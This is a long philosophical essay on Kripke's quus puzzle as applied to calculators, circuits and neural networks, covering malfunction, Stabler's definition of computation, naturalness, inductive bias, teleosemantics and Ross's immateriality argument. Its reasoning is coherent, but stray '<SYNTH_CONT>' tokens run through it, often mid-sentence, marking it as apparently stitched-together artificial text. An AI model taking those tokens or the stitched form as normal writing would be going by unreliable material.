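A functionalist can compare the brain instead to a Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936 and which has as much memory as it needs. A Turing machine can multiply any two numbers. But Kripke remarked that it should be called a Turing program, because it is an abstract object and not a piece of equipment. Any physical copy will sometimes malfunction and will eventually stop working. No copy will give the product of every pair of numbers, so always giving the product cannot be what makes a device run a multiplication program.

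The sceptic can now offer a rival, which Burgess calls nultiplication:

x nult y = x × y, if x and y are both less than N

x nult y = 0, otherwise

Burgess takes N to be a power of 10 safely greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. That is too small, because computers routinely multiply numbers with thousands of digits, and a number with a hundred digits is already larger than the usual estimates of the number of particles. But if N had more *digits* than there are particles, nobody could write it out in full and no machine could store it digit by digit. Whatever any machine has done or will do in multiplying written-out numbers would then fit nultiplication as well as multiplication. The same goes for adding, because although the two-state adder is perfect on paper, an adder made of metal or silicon will wear out after some finite number of columns.

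Because machines can break down, the sceptic can also make his case with small numbers. Suppose a power surge once made a machine give 145 for 12 × 12, and nobody ever entered 12 × 12 again. Its whole record, including the 145, then matches some function other than multiplication.

So far this is the finitude problem applied to a machine instead of a speaker. But we can open a machine and look inside. To compute quus in the usual way, a calculator would need a part that checks whether either number is 57 or more, and ordinary calculators have no such part. A former programmer made this objection in response to the philosopher Edward Feser's 2012 blog post about Buechner's chapter. He argued that if we found a calculator on an alien planet, we could tell from its logic gates whether it was an adding machine or a quadding machine.

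He was right about the original quus, with its cut-off at 57. Knowing how a machine works rules out many quus-like functions that fit its past answers. But it does not rule out a function whose cut-off falls where heat, wear or lack of room changes the machine's answers, because the machine needs no extra part to check for that cut-off. We still need to determine whether those changed answers are mistakes.

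### What counts as a malfunction?

Burgess considers the most important point in the lecture to be Kripke's reply to the common view that breakdowns are irrelevant to what a machine computes, and that a calculator multiplies because it would always give the product if nothing went wrong. Something malfunctions if it is not doing what it is supposed to do, and we cannot learn from physics what a lump of matter is supposed to do. We can say that a device is malfunctioning *as* a multiplier, or that it is working properly *as* a nultiplier, and both statements may describe physical facts. But to say simply that it is malfunctioning, we must already have decided which program it implements, meaning the one it is supposed to carry out.

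Buechner describes the resulting circle. We have to ignore a machine's breakdowns to find out which function it computes, but we have to know which function it computes to tell which events are breakdowns.

An 8-bit adder is a common circuit that adds numbers written with eight binary digits, or bits. The largest number it can show is 255. If someone enters 200 and 100, it gives 44. In binary, 200 is 11001000 and 100 is 01100100, and their sum is 100101100. The sum has nine digits, but the circuit has only eight output wires for them, so it drops the 1 at the front and gives 00101100, which is 44.

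On one description of this event, the circuit was adding and made a mistake, which engineers call an overflow. On another, it was adding modulo 256 and got the right answer. Adding modulo 256 works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, except that the count returns to 0 after 255. Engineers also use the same circuit for negative numbers. The patterns that would otherwise stand for 128 to 255 then stand for −128 to −1, so 11001000 means −56. On this convention, the circuit has correctly added −56 and 100 to get 44. The table compares the three descriptions for this sum and for 100 + 100.

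| Patterns entered | Pattern produced | Adding whole numbers | Adding modulo 256 | Adding with negative numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11001000 and 01100100 | 00101100 | 200 + 100 = 44, wrong | 200 + 100 = 44, right | −56 + 100 = 44, right |
| 01100100 and 01100100 | 11001000 | 100 + 100 = 200, right | 100 + 100 = 200, right | 100 + 100 = −56, wrong |

The circuit does the same thing in every column. An engineer who knew the position of each transistor could predict both output patterns without knowing which column to use, but would still not know which pattern was a mistake.

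Physical damage doesn't change this. Suppose the wire that takes the carry from the fourth binary digit to the fifth melts, so the circuit gives 32 for 24 + 24 instead of 48. Some processors have instructions that deliberately block the carry at fixed points so that one circuit can add several pairs of small numbers at once. If we interpret the damaged circuit as doing the same, it has correctly done two separate sums modulo 16, 1 + 1 = 2 and 8 + 8 = 0. Kripke noted in his book that a designer might even want a machine whose wires melt or whose gears slip, and fuses are in fact designed to melt.

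Philosophers of computing disagree about whether machines make computational mistakes. Tucker (2018), in *Miscomputation*, treats miscomputation as a special kind of malfunction, different from a dead battery, and holds that a theory of computation is deficient if it cannot explain how miscomputation is possible. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, replies that there are only hardware problems and programming errors. This view doesn't answer Kripke, though it may be tidier than Tucker's. A melted wire counts as a hardware problem, or a line of code as an error, only if somebody wanted the machine to do something else.

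One might also reply that a calculator never follows rules at all. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) takes this view, because a computer only acts according to a rule, by a purely mechanical process, and does not understand it. This is sensible as a view of calculators, but a machine acts according to many rules at once. The 8-bit adder acts according to addition modulo 256, ordinary addition for sums up to 255, and endless other rules that agree with these until the circuit wears out. If meaning addition consists in running a program, something has to make one of these rules the standard for judging the machine's answers.

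### What the designer adds

We can tell when a calculator from a shop is faulty because we know what its designers meant it to do. They meant it to add, and they usually say so in the manual, so a calculator that gives 44 for 200 + 100 is faulty. But 44 is the correct answer for a chip specified to add modulo 256. Under a similar rule in the C programming language, storing 300 in an unsigned 8-bit variable leaves 44 there, so that result doesn't mean the computer is faulty.

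The chip's standard of correctness is therefore a kind of derived meaning, which a thing has only because someone else gives or intends it, as with marks on paper. The standard can also vary with the person who supplies it. Suppose a shopkeeper puts the chip in a till, and the till charges 44p for two items costing 200p and 100p. The till is wrong, though the chip is working exactly as its designer intended. Buechner extends the argument from minds to ordinary computers in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018). He asks which of a computer's users gets to stipulate what it computes, and calls the question difficult.

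Kripke asked his audience to imagine a device that had just fallen from the sky, with no designer, or at least none we could ask. Ramos-Díaz describes a similar case, in which people on two planets examine the same device and each group judges it by the function that is standard at home. One group decides that it is a limited machine for computing their function, and the other that it is an excellent machine for computing theirs. The physical facts are the same for both groups and support neither judgement. If either group started using the device for sums, it would then have a standard, but that standard would come from its users.

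According to Kripke, a brain is in the position of the fallen device. No human being designed the first brain, since the designer would have needed a brain, and most functionalists don't want to bring in a god. Burgess adds that even a divine designer would be useless unless he had told us his intentions. We would need to know them to find out what our brains compute, but the sceptic asks whether there is any fact to find out, and a secret intention would still be a fact. Feser objects more convincingly that if a god's intentions settled which program a brain runs, the meaning of a person's thoughts would be no more in the person than the meaning of a sentence is in the ink, and the god would in effect be doing the thinking. Evolution might still take the place of a designer for brains, or training for neural networks, even though neither has intentions.

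Relying on designers is odd here, given how the puzzle began. A designer who means a calculator to add must mean addition and not quaddition, and Kripke's sceptic says that nothing makes this true of anybody. Chiara Manganini argues in *A Sceptical Paradox for Computational Artefacts* (2025) that if there are no facts about what people intend, designers' intentions cannot settle a calculator's function, so the calculator from the shop is as badly off as the one from the sky. The machine argument therefore has two distinct versions. In the first, people do mean addition, and the conclusion is that their meaning it cannot consist in running a program. In the second, the sceptic is right about everything, so neither people nor machines have a standard of correctness. Kripke's talk of designers fits the first version, so he still needs another account of how people mean addition. Ramos-Díaz,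 who also accepts the first version, concludes that human minds cannot be purely physical.

### Stabler's amendment

The computer scientist Edward Stabler heard Kripke give one of the talks and thought that he could do without the designer. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987), Stabler argued that the standard account of what it is to compute a function needs only "a very minor and natural elaboration". On the standard account, a device computes a function if we can read its physical states as inputs and outputs in such a way that the laws of physics guarantee the right output for each input. Stabler's amended definition, which Ramos-Díaz reproduces, has two parts. A system computes a function f if and only if

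1. there is a mapping, In, from sequences of the system's physical input states to the things that f applies to, and a mapping, Out, from sequences of its output states to the values of f; and
2. the laws of physics guarantee that, in certain circumstances, and if the system met its conditions of normal operation for long enough, then whenever it went through an input sequence i, it would go through an output sequence o for which Out(o) = f(In(i)).

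The clause "if the system met its conditions of normal operation for long enough" is meant to deal with the fact that real devices wear out, since a device can compute a function with infinitely many inputs as long as it *would* keep giving the right outputs if it stayed in working order.

Stabler's example is a wire, which is about as simple as a computing device can be. The number of voltage pulses that come out at one end is the same as the number sent in at the other. If n pulses stand for the number n, the wire computes the identity function, which gives back whatever number it receives. Ramos-Díaz uses the same example to argue against Stabler. Suppose that the wire can carry at most 10 pulses, and that nothing comes out if anyone sends more. The wire then fits another function, which Ramos-Díaz calls quidentity. It gives back the same number up to 10 and gives 0 for anything larger.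 (His own definition puts the cut-off one lower, but then the wire's output for 10 wouldn't match the function.) Does the wire compute identity poorly or quidentity very well?

Ramos-Díaz agrees with Buechner that Stabler's answer is circular. A quidentity wire operates normally when it is sent 11 pulses and lets none through, and it would be faulty if it let all 11 through. So saying that the wire would compute identity if it operated normally just means that it would compute identity if it operated as an identity wire should.

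Stabler can answer this objection because "normal" doesn't have to mean "correct". He can list the conditions in purely physical terms, without mentioning identity or any other function. For example, the copper stays below a certain temperature, its resistance stays within a certain range, and nobody cuts it. If the conditions hold, the laws of physics guarantee that every pulse gets through.

But other lists of conditions are equally physical. One of them describes the wire as it is, including whatever makes it fail after 10 pulses, and under those conditions it computes quidentity. By Stabler's definition, the wire computes identity relative to one list and quidentity relative to the other. Ramos-Díaz thinks a device cannot do both, because contradictory statements would then be true of it. I don't think this follows, because there is no contradiction in saying that 11 pulses would get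 through an improved wire and that none would get through this one.

 The 8-bit adder likewise overflows under one description and not under another.

Under Stabler's definition, whether a device computes a given function is an objective matter once we have stated the mappings and the conditions. That is enough for most engineering purposes. But a functionalist account of meaning must also explain why 125 is the speaker's right answer and 5 would be a mistake. The definition does not explain this if her brain computes addition relative to one list of conditions and a quus-like function relative to another.

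Stabler could say that one list deserves priority because it only keeps the device in working order. This is somewhat plausible for the wire and the two-state adder, which handle the millionth pulse or column the same way as the first and would only need to last longer to handle more. It is much less plausible for multiplication, because of the first step of Kripke's argument. A finite automaton in perfect order still cannot multiply every pair of numbers. The conditions would have to give it more and more memory, which would mean replacing the machine with a bigger one rather than maintaining it. Even for the adder, someone has to decide that its melting point is not part of how it works. Perhaps the simplicity of one description could justify that decision, but simplicity is not part of Stabler's definition.

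### Rocks, walls and logic gates

Hilary Putnam and John Searle made a more extreme claim about physical devices and programs. Putnam, who gave up functionalism, argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system that interacts with its surroundings goes through the steps of every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs. Searle held that for any program and any sufficiently complex object, there is some description of the object under which it is running the program. His best-known example was the wall behind him, which he said was running the word processor WordStar. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes both Putnam's and Searle's general claims.

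To illustrate Putnam's argument, take an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock that sits in the sun for four minutes. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because it is warming up and wearing away. Call its states in the four minutes r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. Now let "A" stand for being in r₁ or r₃, and "B" for being in r₂ or r₄. Under this labelling, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. For any other automaton of this kind, there is a labelling under which the rock goes through that automaton's steps, for as many steps as we like.

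Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation, the relation between a physical device and the abstract program it carries out. The rock passes through the right sequence once, but a program also determines what would happen in other circumstances. If the automaton had started in B, it would have gone to A next, but we can't tell from the labelling what the rock would have done if it had started differently. Chalmers therefore requires a device to have a causal structure that matches all the program's transitions, including those that never take place.

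That requirement is still too weak for automata without inputs. Chalmers concedes that any system containing a clock and a dial could meet it, with the dial recording the automaton's starting state and the clock counting the steps. He adds that the states of a serious computation have many parts, and each part must correspond to a separate part of the device and affect the others in the right way. A rock or a wall is very unlikely to pass this test for WordStar.

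Chalmers's reply is convincing against Putnam and Searle, but Kripke needs only two incompatible functions that fit the same device equally well. He doesn't need to claim that a rock runs every program. Ramos-Díaz likewise says that his own version of the argument would survive a solution to the problem of the rock. The 8-bit adder shows why. Under all three descriptions in the table, its parts affect one another just as an adder's parts should, whether or not anyone asks it for a particular sum.

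A single logic gate shows this even more clearly. Imagine a circuit with two input wires and one output wire, each at either high or low voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high. If high voltage stands for 1 (true) and low for 0 (false), the circuit is an AND gate, whose output is true only when both inputs are true. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same circuit is an OR gate, whose output is true when at least one input is true.

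| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 OR 1 = 1 |
| low, high | low | 0 AND 1 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |
| high, low | low | 1 AND 0 = 0 | 0 OR 1 = 1 |
| high, high | high | 1 AND 1 = 1 | 0 OR 0 = 0 |

Engineers use both conventions, so this labelling is not contrived like the one for the rock. The example also doesn't depend on the circuit wearing out, because the table covers every input the circuit could ever receive. *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* lists three choices that people typically consider arbitrary: what meaning to assign to a device's states, where to draw the device's boundary, and which of its states to treat as inputs and outputs.

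A functionalist might try to settle the labels by connecting the gate to the world, but this would not determine whether the gate stands for "and" or "or". Suppose that an open door produces a high voltage, and that a high output sounds an alarm. The alarm will sound if the front door *and* the back door are open. We can equally say that it will stay silent if the front door *or* the back door is shut. The connections settle only when the alarm will sound. More equipment might help if some of it treated truth and falsehood differently, but we would then need to explain what made a state of that equipment count as treating something as true.

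### Functionalism without programs

Not all functionalists compare the mind to a computer program. David Lewis started from what everyone accepts about the mind, for example, that injuries tend to cause pain and that pain tends to make people want it to stop. On his view, to be in pain is to be in whatever state has these typical causes and effects. Kripke believed that his argument would apply to such views with suitable changes. Burgess cannot see how. The argument depends on the gap between an abstract program and its imperfect copies, and Lewis does not say that the mind is a copy of a program.

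Burgess is right that the argument about machines does not apply to Lewis as it stands. But Buechner presents Kripke's refutation of functionalism as a corollary of his case against dispositions, and that case bears on Lewis. If the role of meaning addition by "plus" is just to make people typically answer with the sum, Lewis faces the finitude and error problems again. He could reply that the role includes much more, such as counting marbles and accepting corrections. His view would then be similar to Jackman's holism, and like that holism it would lack a principle it needs for deciding which habits are mistaken.

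## Can simplicity or a history of selection fix the rule?

If something makes a speaker mean addition, it may be a fact outside her own dispositions. Philosophers have proposed two such facts, and both could apply to machines as well as people. One is that addition is simpler or more natural than its quus-like rivals. The other is that evolution or learning shaped the speaker to add rather than quadd.

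### Natural functions

David Lewis made the first proposal in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He thought the naive answer to the sceptic was right, that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big and quadding means doing something different. To defend this, he distinguished natural properties, which make things really alike, from the rest. Having a certain electric charge is perfectly natural, but being grue is not, since green grass before a chosen moment and blue sky after it are both grue. Neither addition nor quaddition is perfectly natural, but quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition joins two unlike cases with an "otherwise". Lewis concluded that quaddition is less eligible to be what someone means, and that when a speaker's use fits several functions equally well, she means the most natural of them.

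Kripke considered simplicity only as evidence, the way a scientist might prefer the simpler of two hypotheses. The sceptic denies that there is any fact about what the speaker meant, so the hypotheses would have nothing to describe. Lewis's proposal avoids this reply because it treats naturalness as part of what determines what she means, rather than as evidence of it.

Naturalness might also help with Smith, whose answers fit addition without carrying. The results of that function depend on the notation. For 19 + 19, it gives 28 in decimal but 0 in binary, where 19 is written 10011. Addition gives 38 in either notation, which is a reason to think it the more natural function. But to conclude that Smith means addition, Lewis has to let naturalness outweigh a poor fit with Smith's answers, and it is unclear by how much. Naturalness must count for enough to rule out Smith's own odd function,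 but not so much that nobody could mean quus, since Kripke's readers can easily mean it.

Boghossian doubts that the idea applies to arithmetic at all. In a passage from his 2015 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he sees "no obvious notion of naturalness" that covers both the properties that make physical things alike and functions. Physics gives some guidance about charge, which appears in laws of nature, but no law of nature separates plus from quus. Counting the words in the definitions won't do either. Take another invented function, ruus:

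x ruus y = 5, if x and y are both less than 57

x ruus y = x + y, otherwise

People who had short words for quus and ruus, but none for plus, would have to define addition with a disjunction, as quus for numbers below 57 and ruus otherwise.

Whether a function obeys algebraic laws is a better measure of its simplicity than length. When we add three numbers, the result is the same whichever two we add first, but with quus it can differ, since (50 quus 50) quus 1 is 5 and 50 quus (50 quus 1) is 101. This difference doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary, so Boghossian's doubt probably doesn't defeat the appeal to simplicity. But we would still need an argument that obeying such laws makes a function easier to mean.

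Another objection is that a speaker can tell what she means by "plus" without looking for the simplest function that fits her past answers. Lewis can reply that naturalness could settle what she means without her knowing anything about it. But speakers are usually right about what they mean, and if that depends on an objective fact about functions, their success looks like luck. Part of this success is easy to explain. Whatever settles the meaning of "plus" also settles the meaning of "By 'plus' I mean plus", so that sentence is true whether she means addition or quaddition. This weakens the objection, although it gives her no reason to answer 125.

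James Shaw adapts Lewis's idea without relying on a theory of natural properties. In a 2023 book, he argues that we mean addition because it is "the most regular and uniform continuation" of the applications that are clearly good, where "regular" has its everyday sense. But the pupil in Wittgenstein's example, who writes 1004 after 1000, also thinks he is going on regularly. Shaw has to explain why the pupil is wrong about this and not just unusual.

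*Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025), a machine-learning paper that uses quus as an example, gives regularity an exact meaning for functions that turn one list into another. A function is filter equivariant if deleting items from a list and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function and then deleting them. Reversing a list is an example. Suppose a filter equivariant function reverses every two-item list. Given A, B, C, it must put B before A, because deleting C has to leave B, A. It must also put C before B, so the result must be C, B, A. The same reasoning works for longer lists, so what the function does to short lists determines what it does to all lists. A function that reverses lists of up to 20 items and leaves longer ones alone is not filter equivariant.

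This shows exactly what is irregular about the quus-like function. But the sceptic will ask why the symmetry has to hold for long lists, just as he asked whether the speaker's "always" meant "always, within that range".

Naturalness can rule out contrived functions like quus, but with real machines the choice is often between two natural functions. The clearest case is the circuit that is an AND gate under one labelling and an OR gate under the other. Swapping true and false turns each function into the other, so neither is more regular than the other. Similarly, addition modulo 256 is associative, just as ordinary addition is.

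### What a learner's bias can do

Anyone who builds a program that learns from examples faces a practical version of the puzzle. Suppose a program has to learn a rule that gives "yes" or "no" for each set of answers to three yes-or-no questions. There are eight possible sets of answers and 256 possible rules. After the program has been given the right result for six of the eight, four rules still fit, one for each combination of results in the two remaining cases. Whatever the program guesses for those two cases, it gets an average of one right across the four rules.

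In 1996 David Wolpert proved one of the so-called no-free-lunch theorems. If every possible function counts equally, every learning method does only as well as guessing, on average, in cases it has not seen. A learner therefore has to favour some functions over others before it sees any examples, which researchers call an inductive bias. Averaged over all possible functions, a program with a bias towards quus would do just as well as one with a bias towards plus.

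Neural networks have their own bias towards simple functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) traces this bias to how a network's internal settings determine the function it computes. For example, many settings make a network give the same answer to every input, while very few produce any particular irregular pattern. Randomly chosen settings therefore produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones.

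That alone does not show that the bias is why networks do well on new cases, since some other feature might be responsible. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports a test in which researchers weakened the bias in one type of network by drawing the initial settings from a wider range. Networks with a weaker bias did significantly worse on new cases when the function they had to learn was simple. This is good evidence that the bias helps, at least with small problems like those studied.

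But "simple" here means simple by one particular measure. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any method of prediction corresponds to some measure of description length, and so has some bias towards simplicity. A program that expected quus would count as favouring simple functions in a language with a short word for quus. So besides finding a simplicity bias in networks, one has to explain why their kind of simplicity matches the problems people give them.

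People can add a bias deliberately. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, trained a small language model to add numbers of up to 20 digits. When the numbers were three or four digits longer, the model got no sums right after ordinary training, but 34 per cent right if the researchers also gave it signals showing which digits belonged in the same column. The signals did not include a procedure for carrying. The researchers attribute most of the model's success on longer numbers to the added bias.

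Results about learning in the limit seem more promising. In this setting, a learner receives an endless series of examples and can revise its hypothesis after each one. It learns a function in the limit if it eventually settles on the right hypothesis and never changes it again. For example, a learner could assume plus until an answer contradicts it, and from then on assume quus with the lowest cut-off that fits the answers so far. If every pair of numbers eventually comes up, this learner will end up with the right function, whether that is plus or quus with any cut-off.

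The guarantee doesn't help the speaker, who has to answer 68 + 57 now. If the function is plus, the learner has the right hypothesis from the start, but it never sees enough examples to rule out every higher cut-off. Barman and colleagues add that such proofs assume the terms in a hypothesis keep the same meaning as the examples go on, which the sceptic disputes. The learner also needs someone to supply the right answers, so there must already be a standard that makes them right.

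A bias can make 125 the likely answer to 68 + 57 without making it the correct one. Suppose that two networks learn from the same sums of numbers below 57, and that the first then answers 125 and the second 5. Their biases explain why they differ, but we can call the second network mistaken only if it was supposed to be learning addition, and neither bias implies that it was. Likewise, people's shared bias towards plus explains why hardly anyone answers 5, but not why 5 would be wrong. Lewis's naturalness, by contrast, is a property of the functions rather than the learner, so a learner with a strange bias could still be wrong.

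### What hoverflies are supposed to do

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, looks to biology for the missing "supposed to". A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its purpose is to pump blood, because pumping is what helped ancestors with hearts survive and reproduce. A diseased heart still has that purpose even if it can no longer pump. Millikan argues that meaning something by a word rests on purposes of this kind. Theories that explain meaning or mental content by such purposes are called teleosemantics.

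Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one place and darts off to intercept passing females. The turn he has to make equals the angle of the female's image from the centre of his retina, minus a tenth of its speed in degrees per second, plus or minus 180. If the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second, the result is 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130 degrees. He presumably does this without calculating, through a mechanism that survived because it made his ancestors turn in this way. His purpose is to turn 130 degrees even if no hoverfly has ever had exactly that image before.

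Suppose that no male ever met a female whose image moved at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. The "quoverfly" rule is to stay put when the image moves at those speeds and to turn as usual otherwise. It fits every past successful chase. Millikan replies that no ancestor caught a female *because* he conformed to the exception, and we can drop the exception without weakening the explanation of his success. In the same way, a red coat with a fur lining keeps its owner warm because it is furry, not because it is furry and red.

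She also imagines that all normal hoverflies have a blind spot for those speeds. Their dispositions would then match the quoverfly rule exactly, but she holds that they would still be supposed to turn. This improves on the dispositional theories because it allows that a whole species could be disposed to make the same mistake. If Smith's sums have a purpose of this kind, he can be wrong every time he fails to carry.

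But a history of selection is finite too. No ancestor ever had the chance to stay put or turn at those speeds, so neither response helped any of them. Millikan's answer works only if the exception really is an addition to a simpler rule. She acknowledges that this assumes an objective difference between natural properties and grue-like ones, and says that her aim is to solve Kripke's puzzle, "not to defend common-sense ontology". So selection gives a reason to hold this particular creature to a rule, but extending the rule to new cases still depends on naturalness.

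For the hoverfly, this is a modest assumption. His ancestors' turns worked because of the geometry of moving bodies, which is the same at 505 degrees per second as at 499. Adding small numbers also works because of facts about the world. A shepherd who joins flocks of 68 and 57 will have 125 sheep, so quadding would give him the wrong count. But nothing would go wrong if he quadded only with numbers larger than any flock or heap.

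Most of our ancestors did no written sums, so evolution can't have selected people for adding in the direct way it selected hoverflies for turning. Millikan answers with the example of rats, which avoid the taste of anything they ate shortly before falling ill. If a rat eats soap and falls ill, avoiding soap becomes one of its purposes, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before and even if an infection caused the illness. The purpose comes from the general mechanism and the rat's own experience. Children likewise inherit general mechanisms for forming concepts, and through these mechanisms, arithmetic lessons give them the purpose of adding.

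Critics have doubted that a theory based on evolutionary history can give purposes to newly learned traits, which have no such history. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, notes that even Justin Garson, who favours a broader theory, concedes that derived purposes like the rat's might solve this problem. A larger gap is that Millikan leaves it to psychologists to describe the human mechanisms. Until someone does, we can't check that these mechanisms turn a finite course of lessons into the purpose of adding and not of quadding. Millikan also does not look for anything in the speaker's consciousness that would justify the answer 125, which was part of what Kripke wanted.

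### Does training give a network purposes?

Neural networks don't have biological ancestors, but training changes their settings according to how well they perform. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that this can be enough. Their title adapts a problem Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up each word but will find only more words, never the things they stand for. A language model seems to be in the same position, because it turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and learns how they relate to one another.

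They answer that a state inside a system can be about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and was selected, by evolution or learning, for doing so. Language models can carry such information indirectly, because people who deal with the world wrote their training text. Most people likewise know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written.

For the second condition, they rely mainly on the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Developers reward answers that people prefer, and people judge answers partly on accuracy. Internal states that help the model give true answers survive because of the information they carry, so a state misrepresents when it leads to a false answer. The model needn't be reliable for its states to have the purpose of carrying information, just as a sperm's purpose is to reach an egg although very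 few do.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that learning to predict text can also be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. They claim only that some internal states have a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on a user's interpretation, and don't conclude that language models understand anything.

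Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that an account of grounding in terms of information and selection is only another description in words, and that "concepts about grounding are not grounding". This is true but does not count against the account, because a theory of digestion is also made of words and can still correctly describe what happens in a stomach.

A better objection is that training is not much like natural selection. The usual method adjusts all of a network's settings at once in the direction that reduces its errors, and no rival networks compete to leave descendants. But the network ends up with the settings it has because of what they helped it do, and on several leading theories of content, learning within one individual's life is enough to establish a purpose. Training can therefore plausibly give a network purposes, which may differ from those its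 designers intended. If a bug in the marking program rewarded the answer 5 for every sum with a large number in it, the network would have been selected for quadding, even if the programmer wanted it to add.

### A network rewarded on sums below 1,000

It is harder to say exactly what a network has been selected for, and Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside worries about how determinate such contents are. Suppose a trainer rewards a network for giving the right sum of two whole numbers, using all 500,500 pairs whose sum is below 1,000 (counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 separately). After training, someone asks the network for 700 + 600. At least four standards fit all the rewards.

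| Standard | 300 + 400 | 700 + 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 700 | 1,300 |
| Addition modulo 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Addition for sums below 1,000, otherwise 5 | 700 | 5 |
| Addition for sums below 1,000 only | 700 | no right answer |

For sums within the training range, selection gives a clear standard of correctness. If the network answers 600 when asked for 300 + 400, it has failed to do what its settings were selected to do, even if it gives that answer every time.

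Millikan's test excludes the third standard because answering 5 outside the training range never earned the network a reward. But answering 1,300 never earned it one either. To say that the network was selected for addition, we have to treat "below 1,000" as describing where training took place, not as part of what the trainer rewarded. This is often reasonable. An astronaut's heart still has the purpose of pumping blood in orbit, though no ancestor's heart ever pumped there. Addition modulo 1,000 is harder to exclude, especially if the network can write only three digits. It would then only ever have added three columns and stopped, so ordinary addition would be the rule with an extra step, the fourth column.

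The answer also depends on how the network gets its results. Suppose it stores 500,500 answers. Each stored answer survived because it was right for one sum, so nothing in the network has a purpose that bears on 700 + 600, and the last row of the table is correct. Suppose instead that a single mechanism adds the digits in each column and passes any carry to the next. That mechanism survived because it gets the next column right, and 700 + 600 puts it in a new situation, as the soap did for the rat. If the network then left out the 1 at the front of 1,300, it would be making a mistake.

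The sceptic can still replace "the next column" with "the next column, up to the hundreds". No sum in the training had a carry out of the hundreds column, so both descriptions fit everything that happened. Training methods also have a history of selection, because researchers tend to keep those that do well on examples held back from training. Perhaps such methods have the purpose of extending rules to new cases, much as Millikan's inherited mechanisms do for children. But the held-back examples were finite too, and often came from the same range as the training examples.

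We can therefore say that the network with the carrying mechanism was selected for plus if we accept either naturalness or Shaw's everyday regularity; otherwise, we should say that its history leaves the matter open. The network's standard of correctness also need not match people's. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a network's states may be partly or wholly "alien", because it develops under different pressures from people. As a mild example, a network selected for addition modulo 1,000 would have a standard of correctness by which the right answer to 700 + 600 is 300.

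## Can the argument count against machines and spare people?

A calculator and a person each give only finitely many answers, and those answers fit infinitely many quus-like functions as well as they fit addition. If this shows that the calculator lacks the concept of addition, it shows that the person lacks it too.

The parity problem is that anyone who wants to use quus against machines alone has to find a difference between machines and people that helps to rule out quus. Most of the obvious differences don't help. People consist of cells, but nothing about cells favours plus. People have feelings, but a feeling, like the headache in Kripke's example, doesn't make 125 the right answer. A calculator has only derived meaning, but that leaves open how its designers came to mean addition. Some philosophers think the difference is that a community corrects a speaker's sums. James Ross, of the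 University of Pennsylvania, thought it was that human thinking is partly immaterial.

### Ross's argument

In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), Ross defended an argument that Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, sets out in three lines:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

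Formal thinking includes adding, squaring and reasoning by modus ponens, the rule for inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p". It is determinate if there is a fact about which function or rule it involves, and that fact rules out every incompatible one. Determinacy in this sense is unrelated to determinism, the view that earlier events fix later ones. Ross concluded only that thinking is not *wholly* physical, and he allowed that it may need a brain, much as a gesture needs a moving hand.

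According to Ross, a person who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22, unless she slipped. He thought this was true of a single sum, however few others she has done. Giving the right answers is not enough for adding. Ross imagined a device that goes to an address, takes out the answer in a sealed envelope and hands it over unopened. The device could produce every answer an adder would, but it would not be adding.

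Ross used quus to support the second premise. If the cut-off is high enough, plus and quus differ only on sums that the machine will wear out before reaching. He argued that no physical feature of the machine, however closely we examine it, rules out quus. He thought the same was true of all physical processes. For example, a falling body obeys the textbook law of falling, but it equally obeys some rival law that differs only in cases that never arise.

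Kripke's sceptic would say that there is no fact about whether the machine adds or quadds. Ross drew a stronger conclusion, that "the machine never adds". He argued that real adding must exclude anything incompatible with it, so a process that doesn't exclude quadding is not adding at all. On his view, a calculator only simulates addition, as a puppet only simulates walking. The simulation may still be very useful, as a flight simulator is for learning to fly.

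Feser thinks that calculators do add, but only because their designers and users intend them to. Oerter (2013), in *What Does Ross Say?*, points out that this is not what Ross wrote. The disagreement doesn't affect the argument about people, since Feser and Ross both hold that a machine's physical properties alone never make it an adder.

### Could it turn out that nobody adds?

A materialist could reject the first premise and say that people only simulate addition too. Ross called this reply "expensive", and Feser develops his reasons. It is hard to believe that nobody has ever added two numbers. Natural science depends on mathematics and logic, so a materialist who denies that anyone really does either undermines the science he appeals to. If nobody ever reasons validly, nobody has reasoned validly to the conclusion that people don't add. And a person who denies that she adds has to understand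 what adding is, as opposed to quadding, so she must already have a determinate thought about addition.

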